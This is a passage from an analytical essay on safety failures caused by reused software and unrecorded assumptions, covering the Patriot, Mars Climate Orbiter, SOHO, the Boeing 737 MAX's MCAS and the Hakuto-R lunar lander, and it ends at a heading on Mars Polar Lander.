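According to the Department of Defense, a second Patriot battery was in range but out of action. It presumably had the same software fault, but it might still have tracked the Scud if its crew had restarted it that afternoon, because the error depends on how long each battery's clock has been running. Identical backups can protect against this kind of fault if their operators restart them at different times.

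Whether a Patriot would have destroyed the Scud's warhead is much less certain. According to the House Committee on Governmental Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile System*, official estimates of Patriot's success fell from 100 percent during the war to 52 percent in 1992, and the Army had high confidence in only 25 percent. In September 1992, GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in about 9 percent of engagements and weaker evidence in another 16 percent. These figures describe the quality of the evidence, so the true success rate could be higher or lower.

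Some critics thought the Patriot's success rate was close to zero. Lewis and Postol (1993), in *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War*, studied news footage that showed many Patriots missing their targets and a few hitting Scuds without destroying the warhead. Peter Zimmerman, another expert witness before the House committee, objected that a Scud moves 35 metres between one video frame and the next, so a hit can look like a late explosion behind the target. That could explain apparent misses of tens of metres, but Postol had testified to misses of hundreds. The experts whom GAO (1992) consulted also considered the footage unreliable because it lacked depth and the picture quality was poor.

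The Scud that hit the barracks also broke up as it re-entered the atmosphere. The House committee thought such break-ups had contributed to Patriot's high failure rate, since the debris made it harder to aim at the warhead. Patriot's record in the rest of the war does not justify much confidence that it would have intercepted this Scud without the rounding error, so the error may not be to blame for all 28 deaths.

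## Mars Climate Orbiter and other spacecraft: assumptions that were never written down

If Skeel is right, the Patriot's tracking program worked only while all the time values it used had the same error, and apparently nobody had written that down. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 after a similar oversight. Engineers had adapted a ground program from an earlier spacecraft, Mars Global Surveyor, and had left out a conversion factor that the code's comments did not clearly explain.

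### The missing factor of 4.45

The orbiter controlled its orientation with reaction wheels, which are motorized flywheels. Sunlight pushing on the solar panels gradually made the wheels spin faster, so small thrusters fired from time to time while the wheels slowed down. Each firing pushed the spacecraft slightly off course. Navigators at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission for NASA, had to allow for these pushes when they calculated the trajectory. They took the figures from a file produced by a ground program called Small Forces.

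The interface specification required the file to use newton-seconds, the metric unit of force multiplied by time, but the program wrote pound-seconds. One pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so a push of 4.45 newton-seconds appeared in the file as 1, and the navigation software read it as 1 newton-second. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the software therefore underestimated the effect of the firings by a factor of 4.45.

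The thrusters also fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected. Mars Global Surveyor had symmetrical solar panels, but the new orbiter had a single array on one side, which caught the sunlight unevenly. Engineers had planned to flip the spacecraft every day to cancel the effect, but the flip was dropped after later studies concluded that it was unnecessary, and nobody told the navigators.

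Mars Climate Orbiter should have passed 226 kilometres above Mars on 23 September 1999. It passed at about 57 kilometres, below the minimum survivable altitude of 80 kilometres. If the error was roughly proportional to the number of thruster firings, the expected number of firings would have put the orbiter only 12 to 17 kilometres too low, and it would probably have survived even with the wrong units in the file.

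### How the factor disappeared

The investigation board named the failure to use metric units as the root cause and said the programmers needed more training in following the interface specification. It did not explain how the error got into the program. Soon after the loss, a JPL official named Gavin said in the Los Angeles Times article *Mars Probe Lost Due to Simple Math Error* that the laboratory did not yet know when or how someone had introduced the error.

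According to the developers' later explanation, which Leveson quotes in her review of spacecraft accidents, the thruster manufacturer supplied its equations in English units. The Mars Global Surveyor team had correctly built the conversion factor of 4.45 into its version, but had not labelled it in a way that the next team recognized. The new orbiter had thrusters of a different size from the same manufacturer, so it needed a new equation. The next team replaced the old equation with the manufacturer's, which removed the conversion.

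A conversion factor could disappear in this way if a programmer converted a thrust of 0.2 pounds to newtons and wrote only the result, 0.89, into an equation. A later reader would have no reason to think that 0.89 was the product of two numbers.

The acceptance test missed the error because the testers compared the program's output with a hand calculation that contained the same error. This resembles a common-mode failure in redundant computers, except that the shared cause was how people understood the task.

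Leveson and Weiss find it surprising that the accident report left out the history of the equation. The board's instructions may partly explain the omission. The board had to find anything that could help another spacecraft due to land on Mars on 3 December, and it published its report only 23 days before that date. For that purpose, telling engineers to check all the units was more useful than tracing the origin of one equation.

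The developers had an obvious interest in making the mistake look understandable, but their account fits the official findings well. Both agree that a written requirement for metric units existed. Leveson also mentions a claim by the journalist James Oberg that JPL never specified the units, which seems unlikely given that agreement. The assumption about units was written down in the interface specification but hidden in the old equation. Anyone who had checked the new program's output against the specification could have found the error without knowing anything about Mars Global Surveyor. A comment beside the old equation would have exposed the error earlier, without anyone having to remember to consult a separate document.

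### Five months of unexplained data

For the first four months of the flight, formatting errors made the files describing thruster firings unusable, so the navigators worked from e-mails telling them when the thrusters had fired. They began using the corrected files in April 1999. Within a week they could see that the files described the firings incorrectly.

The navigators had trouble finding out what was wrong. They measured the spacecraft's speed from the Doppler shift of its radio signal, which shows only motion towards or away from the Earth, and most of the thrust was at right angles to that line. But the spacecraft's own software also calculated the thrust, in the correct units, and transmitted the results to Earth. The navigators did not learn of these transmissions until long after launch. NASA suggests that they knew too little about the spacecraft partly because they assumed it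 was much like Mars Global Surveyor. According to Leveson, managers had accepted a similar argument about the software.

An hour before arrival, the navigators' best estimate of the closest approach had fallen to 110 kilometres. The team had discussed an emergency manoeuvre to raise it but had never prepared one. On 27 September, four days after the loss, the navigators met the spacecraft engineers to discuss the discrepancies, and by 29 September they had found the factor of 4.45. It seems very likely that the same meeting in April would have saved the mission.

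### SOHO and the gyroscope that had stopped

SOHO, a European and American solar observatory, had a similar problem when one group broke a rule that another group knew. In June 1998, controllers lost contact with it for several weeks. The official investigation by NASA/ESA (1998) traced the loss to errors in command sequences sent from the ground and in the controllers' decisions, and found nothing wrong with the spacecraft itself.

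SOHO had three gyroscopes for measuring roll. If something went wrong, an emergency mode that relied on gyroscope A kept the spacecraft pointing at the Sun. Gyroscope B detected excessive roll. Because gyroscopes wear out, the operations team changed several command sequences in early 1997 to run them less. An existing sequence for stopping gyroscope A also switched on a function that would restart it in an emergency. The team changed a different sequence so that it could stop gyroscope A too, but left out the command that switched on the restart function.

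Nobody used the new option for 16 months. Then, on 24 June 1998, a scheduling problem led the team to put two operations on the same day, and the new script stopped gyroscope A:

1. Another faulty sequence left gyroscope B reading 20 times the true roll rate, which triggered the emergency mode. Gyroscope A did not restart.
2. The controllers corrected B's setting but did not notice that A had stopped. During the recovery, the computer applied its usual drift correction to A's reading, interpreted the result as a roll, and fired the thrusters to cancel it. The spacecraft began to roll.
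3. Gyroscope B correctly detected the roll and triggered the emergency mode again. The controllers saw that A showed no roll while B did, decided that B was broken, and turned it off.
4. The thrusters spun the spacecraft faster until it lost control, and then its signal disappeared.

The emergency lasted more than five hours, and checking at any point whether gyroscope A was spinning would have prevented the loss of control.

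Some critical assumptions about the gyroscopes were written down, although Leveson and Weiss write that they were not recorded anywhere. An appendix to the official report describes an e-mail exchange in which an engineer from the spacecraft's manufacturer told the operations team to re-enable the restart function every time they stopped gyroscope A. The operations script also stated that A should be spinning on entry to the emergency mode. But the person who changed the sequence did not know the system well enough to include the command, and nobody outside the operations team heard about the change. The sequence also kept its old name, so a reviewer who looked only at the names in the script would not have noticed the change.

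Testing was also weak. According to NASA's *Million Mile Rescue* (2013), a simulator checked each modification separately but never all of them together. The team was confident because SOHO had recovered from the emergency mode four times before, but those recoveries had not used the modified commands, so they did not show that the new procedure would work.

### Aircraft receivers in space

Satellite navigation receivers proved hard to adapt when the original designers worked for another company and the documents had gone missing. United Space Alliance, which operated the Space Shuttle for NASA, expected a proven aircraft receiver to need little adaptation or testing. Leveson and Weiss report that resolving the software problems took far more time and money than planned. John Goodman, an engineer at the company, found that the documents gave the equations but rarely explained where they came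 from or how the constants were chosen. That information had been in memos and letters, many of which disappeared as people left and companies changed hands.

Goodman also describes how an error can survive from one product to the next. A manufacturer uses modules from its software library in many products. If an error in a module has no effect on an aircraft, the manufacturer may reasonably leave it alone. The error may matter when the module is reused in a spacecraft receiver, because spaceflights last much longer. A list of known but harmless errors would therefore be useful to anyone reusing the module, perhaps more useful than a list of fixed errors.

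The International Space Station had trouble with a different receiver, adapted from a commercial model designed for use on the ground. *Going Up* (Lightsey, 2000) describes five years of design and testing to prepare it for space. After the receiver was activated in April 2002, it had so many software problems that engineers rewrote all three pieces of its code. Gomez (2005) lists inappropriate use of old software among the underlying causes, along with changing requirements, unrealistic schedules and unclear responsibilities, so reuse explains only part of the trouble.

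The Shuttle programme introduced its receiver safely but slowly. According to Goodman and Propst's *Operational Use of GPS Navigation for Space Shuttle Entry*, NASA chose the receiver in 1993 and planned the first flight that would rely on it for 1999, but that flight did not take place until August 2007. Much of the delay had other causes, including the loss of Columbia and the postponed retirement of the radio beacons that the receiver was to replace. Engineers designed the connection so that the receiver could run through a whole flight without influencing navigation. They also added checks that rejected its results if, for example, they disagreed with its own previous position projected forward. In 2006 and 2007, four missions used a single receiver alongside the old beacon equipment during re-entry before Endeavour flew without the beacon equipment.

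### Reusing the specification instead of the code

Leveson and Weiss think engineers usually reuse the wrong thing. Their evidence includes the Goddard programme, where reuse was 70 percent in the next project but soon dwindled. The figure comes from a personal communication, and they give no data for later projects, so it is weak evidence for how fast reuse declines in general. Their explanation is still convincing. People build a new spacecraft because they want it to do something different, so the software has to change too. *Fatal Software Failures in Spaceflight* (Prause, Gerlich and Gerlich, 2024) calls the industry's experience with reuse "mixed".

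Leveson and Weiss propose going back a step and reusing the specification, then writing or generating new code from it. They argue that coding is a small part of the work on control software, and costs little compared with proving that old code is safe in a new system. The specification would need to contain four things that are often missing:

- the reasons for each design decision
- the assumptions about the surroundings, including how other components behave
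- links from each system requirement through the design to the code, and back again
- the original hazard analysis, with the safety rules that came out of it.

An *intent specification* organizes this information into several levels. A high level states goals, requirements and hazards, the next gives the engineering principles that address them, and a third describes how each component behaves from the outside. Lower levels cover the detailed design and the code. Each item links to the higher-level items that explain why it is there.

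Leveson and Weiss tried the method on SPHERES, a set of small satellites that MIT built for experiments inside the International Space Station. The specification lists the hazard of pressure above 4,500 pounds per square inch in the propulsion system, which could cause an explosion and injure an astronaut. It links this hazard to a rule requiring mechanical protection and to two disks that burst before the tank does. According to another entry, two thrusters can turn or push the satellite along one axis, assuming that its mass is uniformly distributed. If a later team wanted to attach a heavy camera to one side, they could use that entry to find which part of the design to check again. The specification for Mars Climate Orbiter could have similarly linked the shape of the solar array to the number of thruster firings.

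Weiss spent about six person-weeks building a library of reusable specifications and a simulation. She then added a second satellite and a new control program in under an hour, and ran the simulation to check the result. This shows that the parts of a well-organized specification can be combined quickly, but it is much weaker evidence about safety. The second satellite was the same kind as the first and operated in the same environment, so the old assumptions were unlikely to be wrong. Nobody generated or flew code from the new specification, or compared the results with those of a team that reused code in the usual way. Leveson and Weiss say the idea needs more thorough validation in realistic projects.

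A better test would have been to give engineers a specification containing an assumption that was false in the new system and see how many noticed. The aircraft collision-avoidance system TCAS provides some evidence from practice, since its developers had changed the specification before the code for about a decade, but it remained the same system throughout. In *A Framework for Software Reuse in Safety-Critical System of Systems*, Warren (2008) later combined component specifications with a hazard analysis for reuse and applied the approach to a generic piece of aircraft software.

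Writing new code also means giving up the old code's service record, a drawback that Leveson and Weiss give little attention. Their argument is strongest when the new system differs so much from the old one that this record is of little use.

### Putting the assumptions in the code

A rival proposal is to keep the code and attach the assumptions to it. The computer scientist Bertrand Meyer developed this approach, called *design by contract*. For each routine, the programmer writes a precondition, which states what must be true before another part of the program may call it, and a postcondition, which states what must be true when it finishes. The computer can check both as the program runs. For the conversion that failed on Ariane 5, the precondition would have been that the value fits into 16 bits.

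Jean-Marc Jézéquel and Meyer argued in a 1997 article, *Design by Contract: The Lessons of Ariane*, that this method would probably have prevented the loss. They accepted that engineers might have turned the checks off in flight to save computing time. But they said a check could still have failed during testing, and reviewers would have seen the limit in the code and compared it with the new rocket's trajectory.

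Ken Garlington, an engineer who worked on flight-control software, replied that the contract would probably not have helped. Because the specification omitted Ariane 5's trajectory, reviewers would have had nothing to compare the limit with, and tests that used the old trajectory would not have violated the precondition. Writing and checking contracts also takes effort and can introduce errors.

Garlington has the better argument about testing, because a check can fail in a test only if somebody supplies a value that violates it. In flight, the check would have detected the overflow, but the computer detected it anyway and shut down in response. Jézéquel and Meyer are more convincing about reviews. According to Leveson, the official inquiry found that the documents' structure made it hard to review the critical decisions and the reasons for them. A limit written beside the conversion would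 at least have given an outsider a reason to ask how fast the new rocket would fly.

Contracts would have varied in usefulness for the other spacecraft. On SOHO, a program could have been written to stop any command sequence from finishing with gyroscope A stopped and its restart function off. That rule is simple, and somebody already knew it. For Mars Climate Orbiter, an ordinary range check might easily have missed the error, because the same number can be plausible in either unit. The program would have needed to store the unit with the number or compare its result with the spacecraft's.

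### Assumptions that nobody noticed making

Both proposals depend on someone knowing what to write down. Nobody can list every assumption behind a program, and people rarely record assumptions they don't know they are making. The Patriot's designers, for example, may never have thought about the system running continuously for 100 hours. Leveson accepts a version of this objection when she writes that engineers now build systems whose interactions they cannot completely anticipate.

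The objection is weaker for the spacecraft in this section than it first appears. The Mars Global Surveyor team knew about the conversion, the orbiter's engineers knew about the extra thruster firings, and the manufacturer's engineer knew about gyroscope A, but in each case the knowledge did not reach the person who needed it. Better records, kept where people make changes, could have prevented all three errors. The case of the receivers is less clear because so many of the documents have disappeared.

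Starting with the differences between the old system and the new one probably helps engineers find assumptions that nobody has noticed. An engineer might not have been able to list everything that Small Forces assumed, but could have listed the new thrusters and the lopsided solar array, then asked which calculations depended on them. Engineers will still miss some differences, which is a good reason to run the reused software in its new surroundings for a while before anything depends on its output, as the Shuttle engineers did with their receiver.

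## Boeing 737 MAX: a flight-control function extended to low speed

Boeing designed the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), flight-control software on the 737 MAX passenger jet, for rare manoeuvres at high speed. During flight testing in 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speed and made it more powerful, but did not send the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), a revised safety assessment. The outdated assumptions in this case came from an earlier version of the same function on the same aircraft, whereas the spacecraft teams inherited most of theirs from earlier projects. The 737 MAX entered service in 2017, and MCAS contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

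### Why larger engines led to new software

Angle of attack is the angle between a wing and the oncoming air. A larger angle gives more lift, up to a point. Beyond that the wing stalls, meaning it loses much of its lift, and the pilot has to push the nose down to recover.

In 2011 Boeing faced competition from a more efficient Airbus and decided to put new engines on the existing 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. The 737 dates from the 1960s and sits close to the ground. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the previous model's engines cleared the ground by only 17 inches. The new engines were larger, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher up.

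The Seattle Times' *The inside story of MCAS*, based on interviews and internal documents, reports that wind-tunnel tests in 2012 showed the big engine casings producing extra lift at a high angle of attack, which helped to push the nose up. In a steep banked manoeuvre called a wind-up turn, a pilot pulling back on the control column might suddenly feel less resistance, whereas the FAA requires the force to change smoothly. Engineers tried adding small metal vanes to the wings, but these did not help enough.

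MCAS solved the problem by swivelling the whole horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. This made the control column feel right again. Pilots normally raise and lower the nose with the elevators, hinged flaps at the back of the stabilizer. MCAS operated only when the pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps up. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) describes its purpose as keeping the handling consistent with earlier 737s.

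### The version on the tanker

Boeing had already put a system called MCAS on the KC-46A, a US Air Force refuelling tanker based on the 767 airliner. That system also moved the stabilizer in a wind-up turn. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure lists several safeguards in the tanker's version: it used at least two angle-of-attack sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation, had limited power to push the nose down, and let pilots override it by pulling back on the controls. On the 737 MAX, MCAS stayed active even when pilots pulled back, according to Quartz's summary of a Wall Street Journal report.

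The 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight, alternating between them. A person familiar with the design told The Seattle Times that this was because, if MCAS needed both sensors, the failure of either would disable it. A pilot might then find it unavailable when it was needed, or an airline might have to take the aircraft out of service.

Boeing's own requirements suggest that losing MCAS was not very serious. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a report by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, says Boeing classed the loss as "minor" and allowed a probability of 1 in 1,000. In a limited simulator session, the reviewers flew high-speed wind-up turns without MCAS and noticed nothing unsafe. Shutting down Ariane 5's inertial reference system was fatal because the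 rocket could not fly without it, but an airliner could manage without MCAS. Switching MCAS off whenever the two sensors disagreed would therefore have done little harm.

### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

The design changed in several steps:

1. The first version needed two signs of an extreme manoeuvre, a high angle of attack and a high G-force (the vertical acceleration that presses people into their seats in a tight turn). It could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees.
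2. In 2016, test pilots found that the aircraft also handled poorly near a stall at low speed. Boeing decided to use MCAS there too.
3. A tail surface has less effect in slower air, so engineers raised the limit at low speed to 2.5 degrees per activation.
4. An aircraft in a low-speed stall does not experience a high G-force, so they removed that condition.
5. A false reading from one angle-of-attack sensor could now activate MCAS in ordinary flight, and activate it again if the reading stayed high. The stabilizer's nose-down limit was about 4.7 degrees from its position in level flight, so two activations could take it there.

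The person familiar with the design told The Seattle Times that the G-force condition was there to determine when the system operated. The engineers did not regard it as a protection, but it would have protected the aircraft anyway, because a faulty angle-of-attack sensor during a gentle climb would have met only one of the two conditions. AECL knew that it was leaving protective circuits out of the Therac-25, whereas the G-force condition was easier to remove without much thought because nobody had listed it as a safeguard. Engineers who loosen the conditions for an automatic action should therefore ask what else those conditions have been preventing.

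Boeing's programme leaders approved the MCAS redesign on 30 March 2016. A few hours later, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual, writing that it "only operates WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". The FAA official who approved the request did not know about the redesign, and the House committee could not establish whether the pilot did.

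### Safety judgements made for the first version

Boeing's safety assessment graded possible failures by severity. A "major" failure adds to the crew's workload but should not cause serious injuries. Its probability must be below 1 in 100,000, and a single sensor is normally reliable enough to meet that limit. A "hazardous" failure could seriously injure or kill a few people and usually calls for more than one sensor. A "catastrophic" failure could destroy the aircraft.

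According to The Seattle Times, Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS wrongly moved the stabilizer in normal flight, either by 0.6 degrees or for three seconds at 0.27 degrees per second (0.81 degrees in total). It rated both failures as major. It rated the same failure during a wind-up turn as hazardous, but calculated that this would happen only once in 223 trillion flight hours because both the turn and the failure were so rare. Boeing concluded that one sensor was enough.

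This calculation relied on the operational profile. The Joint Authorities Technical Review observed that Boeing factored in a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in the relevant part of the flight envelope, which was not standard practice. The review considered that figure to be meant for choosing flight tests. The 223 trillion hours also had little bearing on the crashes, because both began in normal flight, where the rarity of wind-up turns did not make them less likely.

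Boeing kept the major rating for normal flight after the redesign. According to AirlineRatings, Indonesia's investigators found that because of this rating, Boeing did not test the full 2.5 degrees or repeated activation in a simulator. Those tests could have shown that the rating was wrong. The investigators also found that the higher limit allowed far more movement than the original safety assessment specified, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia’s devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019).

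The person familiar with the design said that Boeing did analyse the low-speed version, but did not revise the documents it had sent to the FAA because it found the effects of a failure less serious at low speed. An FAA spokesman said that the change needed no new assessment because it did not affect the most critical phase of flight, at higher cruising speeds.

This argument has some basis in physics. Aerodynamic force grows roughly with the square of speed, so 2.5 degrees of stabilizer movement at one speed produces about the same force as 0.6 degrees at twice that speed. But the stabilizer stays where MCAS leaves it unless something moves it back. If the aircraft then dives and doubles its speed, the same 2.5 degrees produces about four times as much force. A second activation increases the force further.

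### How quickly pilots respond

Boeing's assessment also depended on pilots to correct an unwanted activation. FAA guidance for test flights often assumes that a pilot takes one second to recognize a problem and three more to react. At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS would move the stabilizer 1.08 degrees in those four seconds, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome.

The higher limit made this assumption about pilot reaction time much more important. At 0.27 degrees per second, a movement of 0.6 degrees ends after 2.2 seconds, before the pilot is expected to react, while a movement of 2.5 degrees continues for 9.3 seconds. A slow response could therefore more than double the size of a single activation under the new limit, but would have made no difference under the old one.

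The three-second figure dates back at least to FAA guidance from 1968, when crews monitored their autopilots constantly. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies supporting it, and a NASA study of airline pilots had found substantially longer response times, even when the pilots expected the event.

In 2012, two Boeing test pilots tried to stop a runaway stabilizer during a simulated wind-up turn. One reacted in about four seconds, but the other took more than ten and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing mentioned this slow response in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the House committee found no sign that anyone told the FAA. The test concerned the original high-speed manoeuvre, so Boeing had reason to doubt the assumption about pilots even before it extended MCAS.

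### Repeated activation

In December 2015, a Boeing engineer asked whether the failure of a single angle-of-attack sensor could make MCAS dangerous. In June 2016, a test pilot found that MCAS kept undoing his stabilizer adjustments at low speed. When an engineer asked what would happen with a faulty sensor, a colleague answered, wrongly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. Another wrote that he did not think the repeated movements were a safety issue, except that a pilot could fight them and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", meaning the stabilizer would be far out of position.

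Participants in a meeting on 22 June decided against a redesign. Boeing later said its experts had expected crews to manage the problem with familiar techniques. It had judged repeated activation no worse than a single one, which is true if the pilot fully cancels each movement before the next. Otherwise the movements add up. When Indonesia's investigators tested repeated activation in a simulator, the control column became too heavy to move after two activations that the pilot did not counter.

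### Two crashes and two false readings

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. On both flights, one sensor falsely indicated a high angle of attack, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times on the first flight and four times on the second. The false reading also set off a stall warning and made the speed and altitude displays unreliable. Boeing had not tested how pilots would respond to MCAS amid so many other alerts.

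The Lion Air sensor had been miscalibrated during refurbishment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). On the Ethiopian flight, the data suggest that something, probably a bird, suddenly destroyed the sensor. Both accidents involved a component failure, unlike the crash of the lunar lander Hakuto-R Mission 1, in which every component worked. But the MCAS software did what its designers had specified for a high reading.

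Such sensor failures were also foreseeable. The House committee cites a Bloomberg count of at least 140 cases since the early 1990s in which birds, ground equipment or other hazards damaged these sensors on US aircraft. Although engineers could not prevent every failure, they could limit the effect of a single false reading.

The certification rules did not push Boeing to look closely at how the angle-of-attack sensors could affect the aircraft through MCAS. The 737 MAX's angle-of-attack sensing system was unchanged from the previous model. Under the FAA's Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer has to assess the parts of an aircraft that it changes and the parts that the change affects. MCAS did not affect the sensors, so they did not need a new assessment, although they could now affect the stabilizer through MCAS. Members of the Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that manufacturers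 also assess the parts that affect a change. With that addition, the rule would have required Boeing to examine how the unchanged sensors could endanger the aircraft through MCAS.

### Did Boeing reuse code, a design or confidence?

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing told the FAA in a presentation that MCAS had not counted as "new/novel" because a similar system already existed on the 767 tanker, according to HeraldNet's *After Lion Air crash, Boeing upheld its flight control system*. The classification mattered because the FAA has to be closely involved in certifying new and novel features. In 2019, however, Boeing told The Seattle Times that the two systems shared only a name and a similar function, and had completely different avionics.

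Both statements could be accurate, but if the avionics were completely different, the tanker's record provided little evidence that the 737 MAX was safe. It also seems unlikely that Boeing copied much code. The two aircraft clearly shared a design idea, moving the stabilizer to correct the handling in a wind-up turn, but Boeing used it on the 737 MAX without the tanker's safeguards. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought these differences were important enough that Boeing should have presented MCAS to the FAA as novel.

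It is harder to establish whether the tanker made anyone more confident during certification, because the presentation came afterwards. Documents from 2013 show Boeing employees relying on a different precedent, an existing 737 function called Speed Trim. They worried that emphasizing MCAS as a new function could lead to "greater certification and training impact", and agreed to describe it outside the company as an addition to Speed Trim. Boeing says it repeatedly told regulators about MCAS and called it new. The House committee accepts that some of Boeing's communications did so, but criticizes the strategy.

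Boeing had a commercial reason to stress the 737 MAX's continuity with earlier 737s. Two people familiar with the discussions told The Seattle Times that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a substantial rebate on every aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. A former employee put the rebate at $1 million per aircraft.

The evidence that Boeing relied on earlier safety judgements is much stronger within the 737 MAX programme itself. When MCAS was a weak function for extreme manoeuvres, Boeing rated an unwanted activation as major, accepted a single sensor and relied on pilots to respond quickly. It kept all three judgements when it made MCAS stronger and extended it to low speed. This was reuse in the sense that Boeing gave an existing design a new purpose, although the design stayed on the same aircraft. The engineers working on the Shuttle's receiver had to search for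 another company's lost memos, but the people who extended MCAS could have asked the people who had analysed it, and in some cases they were probably the same people.

### The redesign and the rules since

The version of MCAS now in service resembles the tanker's in several ways. The table is based on information from the House committee, The Seattle Times and Boeing.

| Version | Trigger | Movement per activation | Repeated activation |
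|---|---|---|---|
| KC-46A tanker | High angle of attack, with two sensors compared | Limited | No |
| 737 MAX, first design | High angle of attack and high G-force | Up to 0.6 degrees | Apparently not considered in the safety assessment |
| 737 MAX at the time of the crashes | High angle of attack from one sensor | Up to 2.5 degrees at low speed | Yes |
| 737 MAX, redesigned | High angle of attack, with two sensors in agreement | Never more than the pilot can overcome with the column | No |

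Comparing two sensors does not show which one is wrong, but MCAS can stay off whenever they disagree. If both sensors gave the same false reading, for example because of a shared calibration error, the comparison would not detect it. The other two changes would still help, because MCAS can act only once and the pilot can overcome it.

In December 2020, the US Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires airliner manufacturers to give the FAA details of any system that operates important flight controls without a pilot's command, including how it can fail. Manufacturers must also report later design changes that would materially alter what they submitted. The FAA must check at several milestones during certification whether changes to a system have made it novel or unusual. This requirement closely fits the case of MCAS, which became a different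 function in March 2016, partway through certification, after the FAA had seen its earlier form.

The Act also required the FAA to begin revising the Changed Product Rule so that manufacturers evaluate each change as part of the whole aircraft. In August 2024 the FAA issued a new rule on system safety assessments, based on proposals that an advisory group had made more than 20 years earlier. The Joint Authorities Technical Review had urged the FAA to speed up that work because the delay allowed manufacturers to keep using what the review called "geriatric guidance".

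## Hakuto-R Mission 1: a crash in which every component worked

On 26 April 2023, Japanese time, the software on the lunar lander Hakuto-R Mission 1 ignored true readings from a working sensor, whereas MCAS had acted on false readings from faulty ones. The lander, which belonged to ispace, a Tokyo company that carries payloads to the Moon for customers, ran out of fuel about 5 kilometres above the surface and fell. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *Japanese Lunar Lander Hakuto-R M1 Failed Due to Software Error* (2023), the lander's cargo included a 10-kilogram rover from the United Arab Emirates and a baseball-sized one from Japan's space agency and the toy company Takara Tomy.

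### The descent into Atlas Crater

The lander had two sources of information about its altitude. An inertial measurement unit senses acceleration and rotation, from which a computer can calculate how far a spacecraft has moved since its last known position. A laser rangefinder measures the distance to the ground. ispace (2023) published its analysis of the flight data a month after the crash, and SpaceNews reported further details from the company's briefing:

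1. The lander began its descent at 0:40 from an altitude of about 100 kilometres. The altitude calculated from the inertial unit converged with the laser's measurements.
2. On its way to a landing site inside Atlas Crater, the lander crossed the crater's rim. The ground dropped by about 3 kilometres, and the laser correctly reported that the altitude had jumped.
3. The software compared this reading with its own estimate. The gap was larger than the designers had allowed for, so the software classed the reading as a sensor fault and stopped using the laser's data.
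4. The lander completed its planned braking. At about 1:43, the scheduled landing time, it was upright and descending at less than 1 metre per second. Its estimated altitude was zero, but its real altitude was about 5 kilometres.
5. It kept descending slowly under power until it had no propellant left, then fell and hit the surface at more than 100 metres per second.

At 1 metre per second, the remaining 5 kilometres would have taken about 83 minutes, longer than the whole descent up to that point. A free fall from that height in lunar gravity lasts about 80 seconds and ends at roughly 127 metres per second, which fits the company's figure.

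The drop at the rim explains only about 3 of the 5 kilometres, and the company's announcement does not explain the rest. The ground may have continued to slope down beyond the rim, or the inertial estimate may have drifted once the laser was no longer correcting it.

The evidence for the main sequence of events is much better than for the Patriot at Dhahran, because the lander transmitted data until it crashed. Mehta's *Moon Monday #129* reports that amateur radio observers who had monitored the lander's signal independently worked out that it had gone into free fall. They reached that conclusion in mid-May, before ispace published its own.

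### A landing site chosen after most of the testing

The company originally planned to land in Lacus Somniorum, a lava plain with few craters. It changed the site after the critical design review, a formal check of the detailed design, in February 2021. Mehta reports that Ryo Ujiie, ispace's technology chief, said the company chose Atlas only a month before the December 2022 launch. AP also describes a last-minute switch. SpacePolicyOnline dates the change to February 2021, but this seems to be a misreading of the company's statement.

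Ujiie told reporters that the change was meant "to maximize the benefit of the mission" for ispace and its customers. ispace (2022) announced the new site that November. It listed long periods of sunlight and good communication with the Earth among the selection criteria, and said the site met the mission's technical specifications. Lacus Somniorum remained on the list of alternatives.

The company had run many landing simulations but later concluded that they had not adequately covered the terrain on the new route. This gap was more avoidable than the Patriot's untested running time, which may never have appeared in any requirement. The crater was on maps of the Moon, and according to Mehta the simulations already used real terrain data. A single simulated flight over the rim would very likely have made the software reject the laser's readings, if the simulation had included the rejection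 rule and a realistic rangefinder.

The American engineering organization Draper had developed the software. Ujiie did not blame Draper, and linked the problem to the requirements ispace had set. As far as anyone has reported, the code met those requirements.

### A safety check outside its own verified range

The rule that rejected the laser's readings was a safety measure. A broken rangefinder might give a false altitude and cause the lander to brake too early or too late, and Ujiie said that ignoring such readings was a deliberate choice to make the control system more robust. The rule relied on the assumption that a large gap between the reading and the estimate meant a broken sensor. This assumption is reasonable over a plain, but it was false over the rim of Atlas, where the ground suddenly drops by 3 kilometres.

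The rule therefore had an operating envelope, which depended on the tallest step in the ground along the route, and nobody had verified it for the new route. Engineers tend to assume that an extra check can only help, and may not ask where it will stop working. On this flight the lander would probably have been better off without the rule, since the laser would then have corrected the estimate at the rim.

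The two altitudes were also different quantities. A laser measures height above whatever is directly below it. An inertial unit cannot sense the ground, so it tracks height relative to a reference level. Over flat ground the two figures agree if both instruments work, but when a lander crosses a cliff they should differ even if both are accurate. The software treated this difference as evidence of a fault in one instrument.

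### Mars Polar Lander: a false signal accepted

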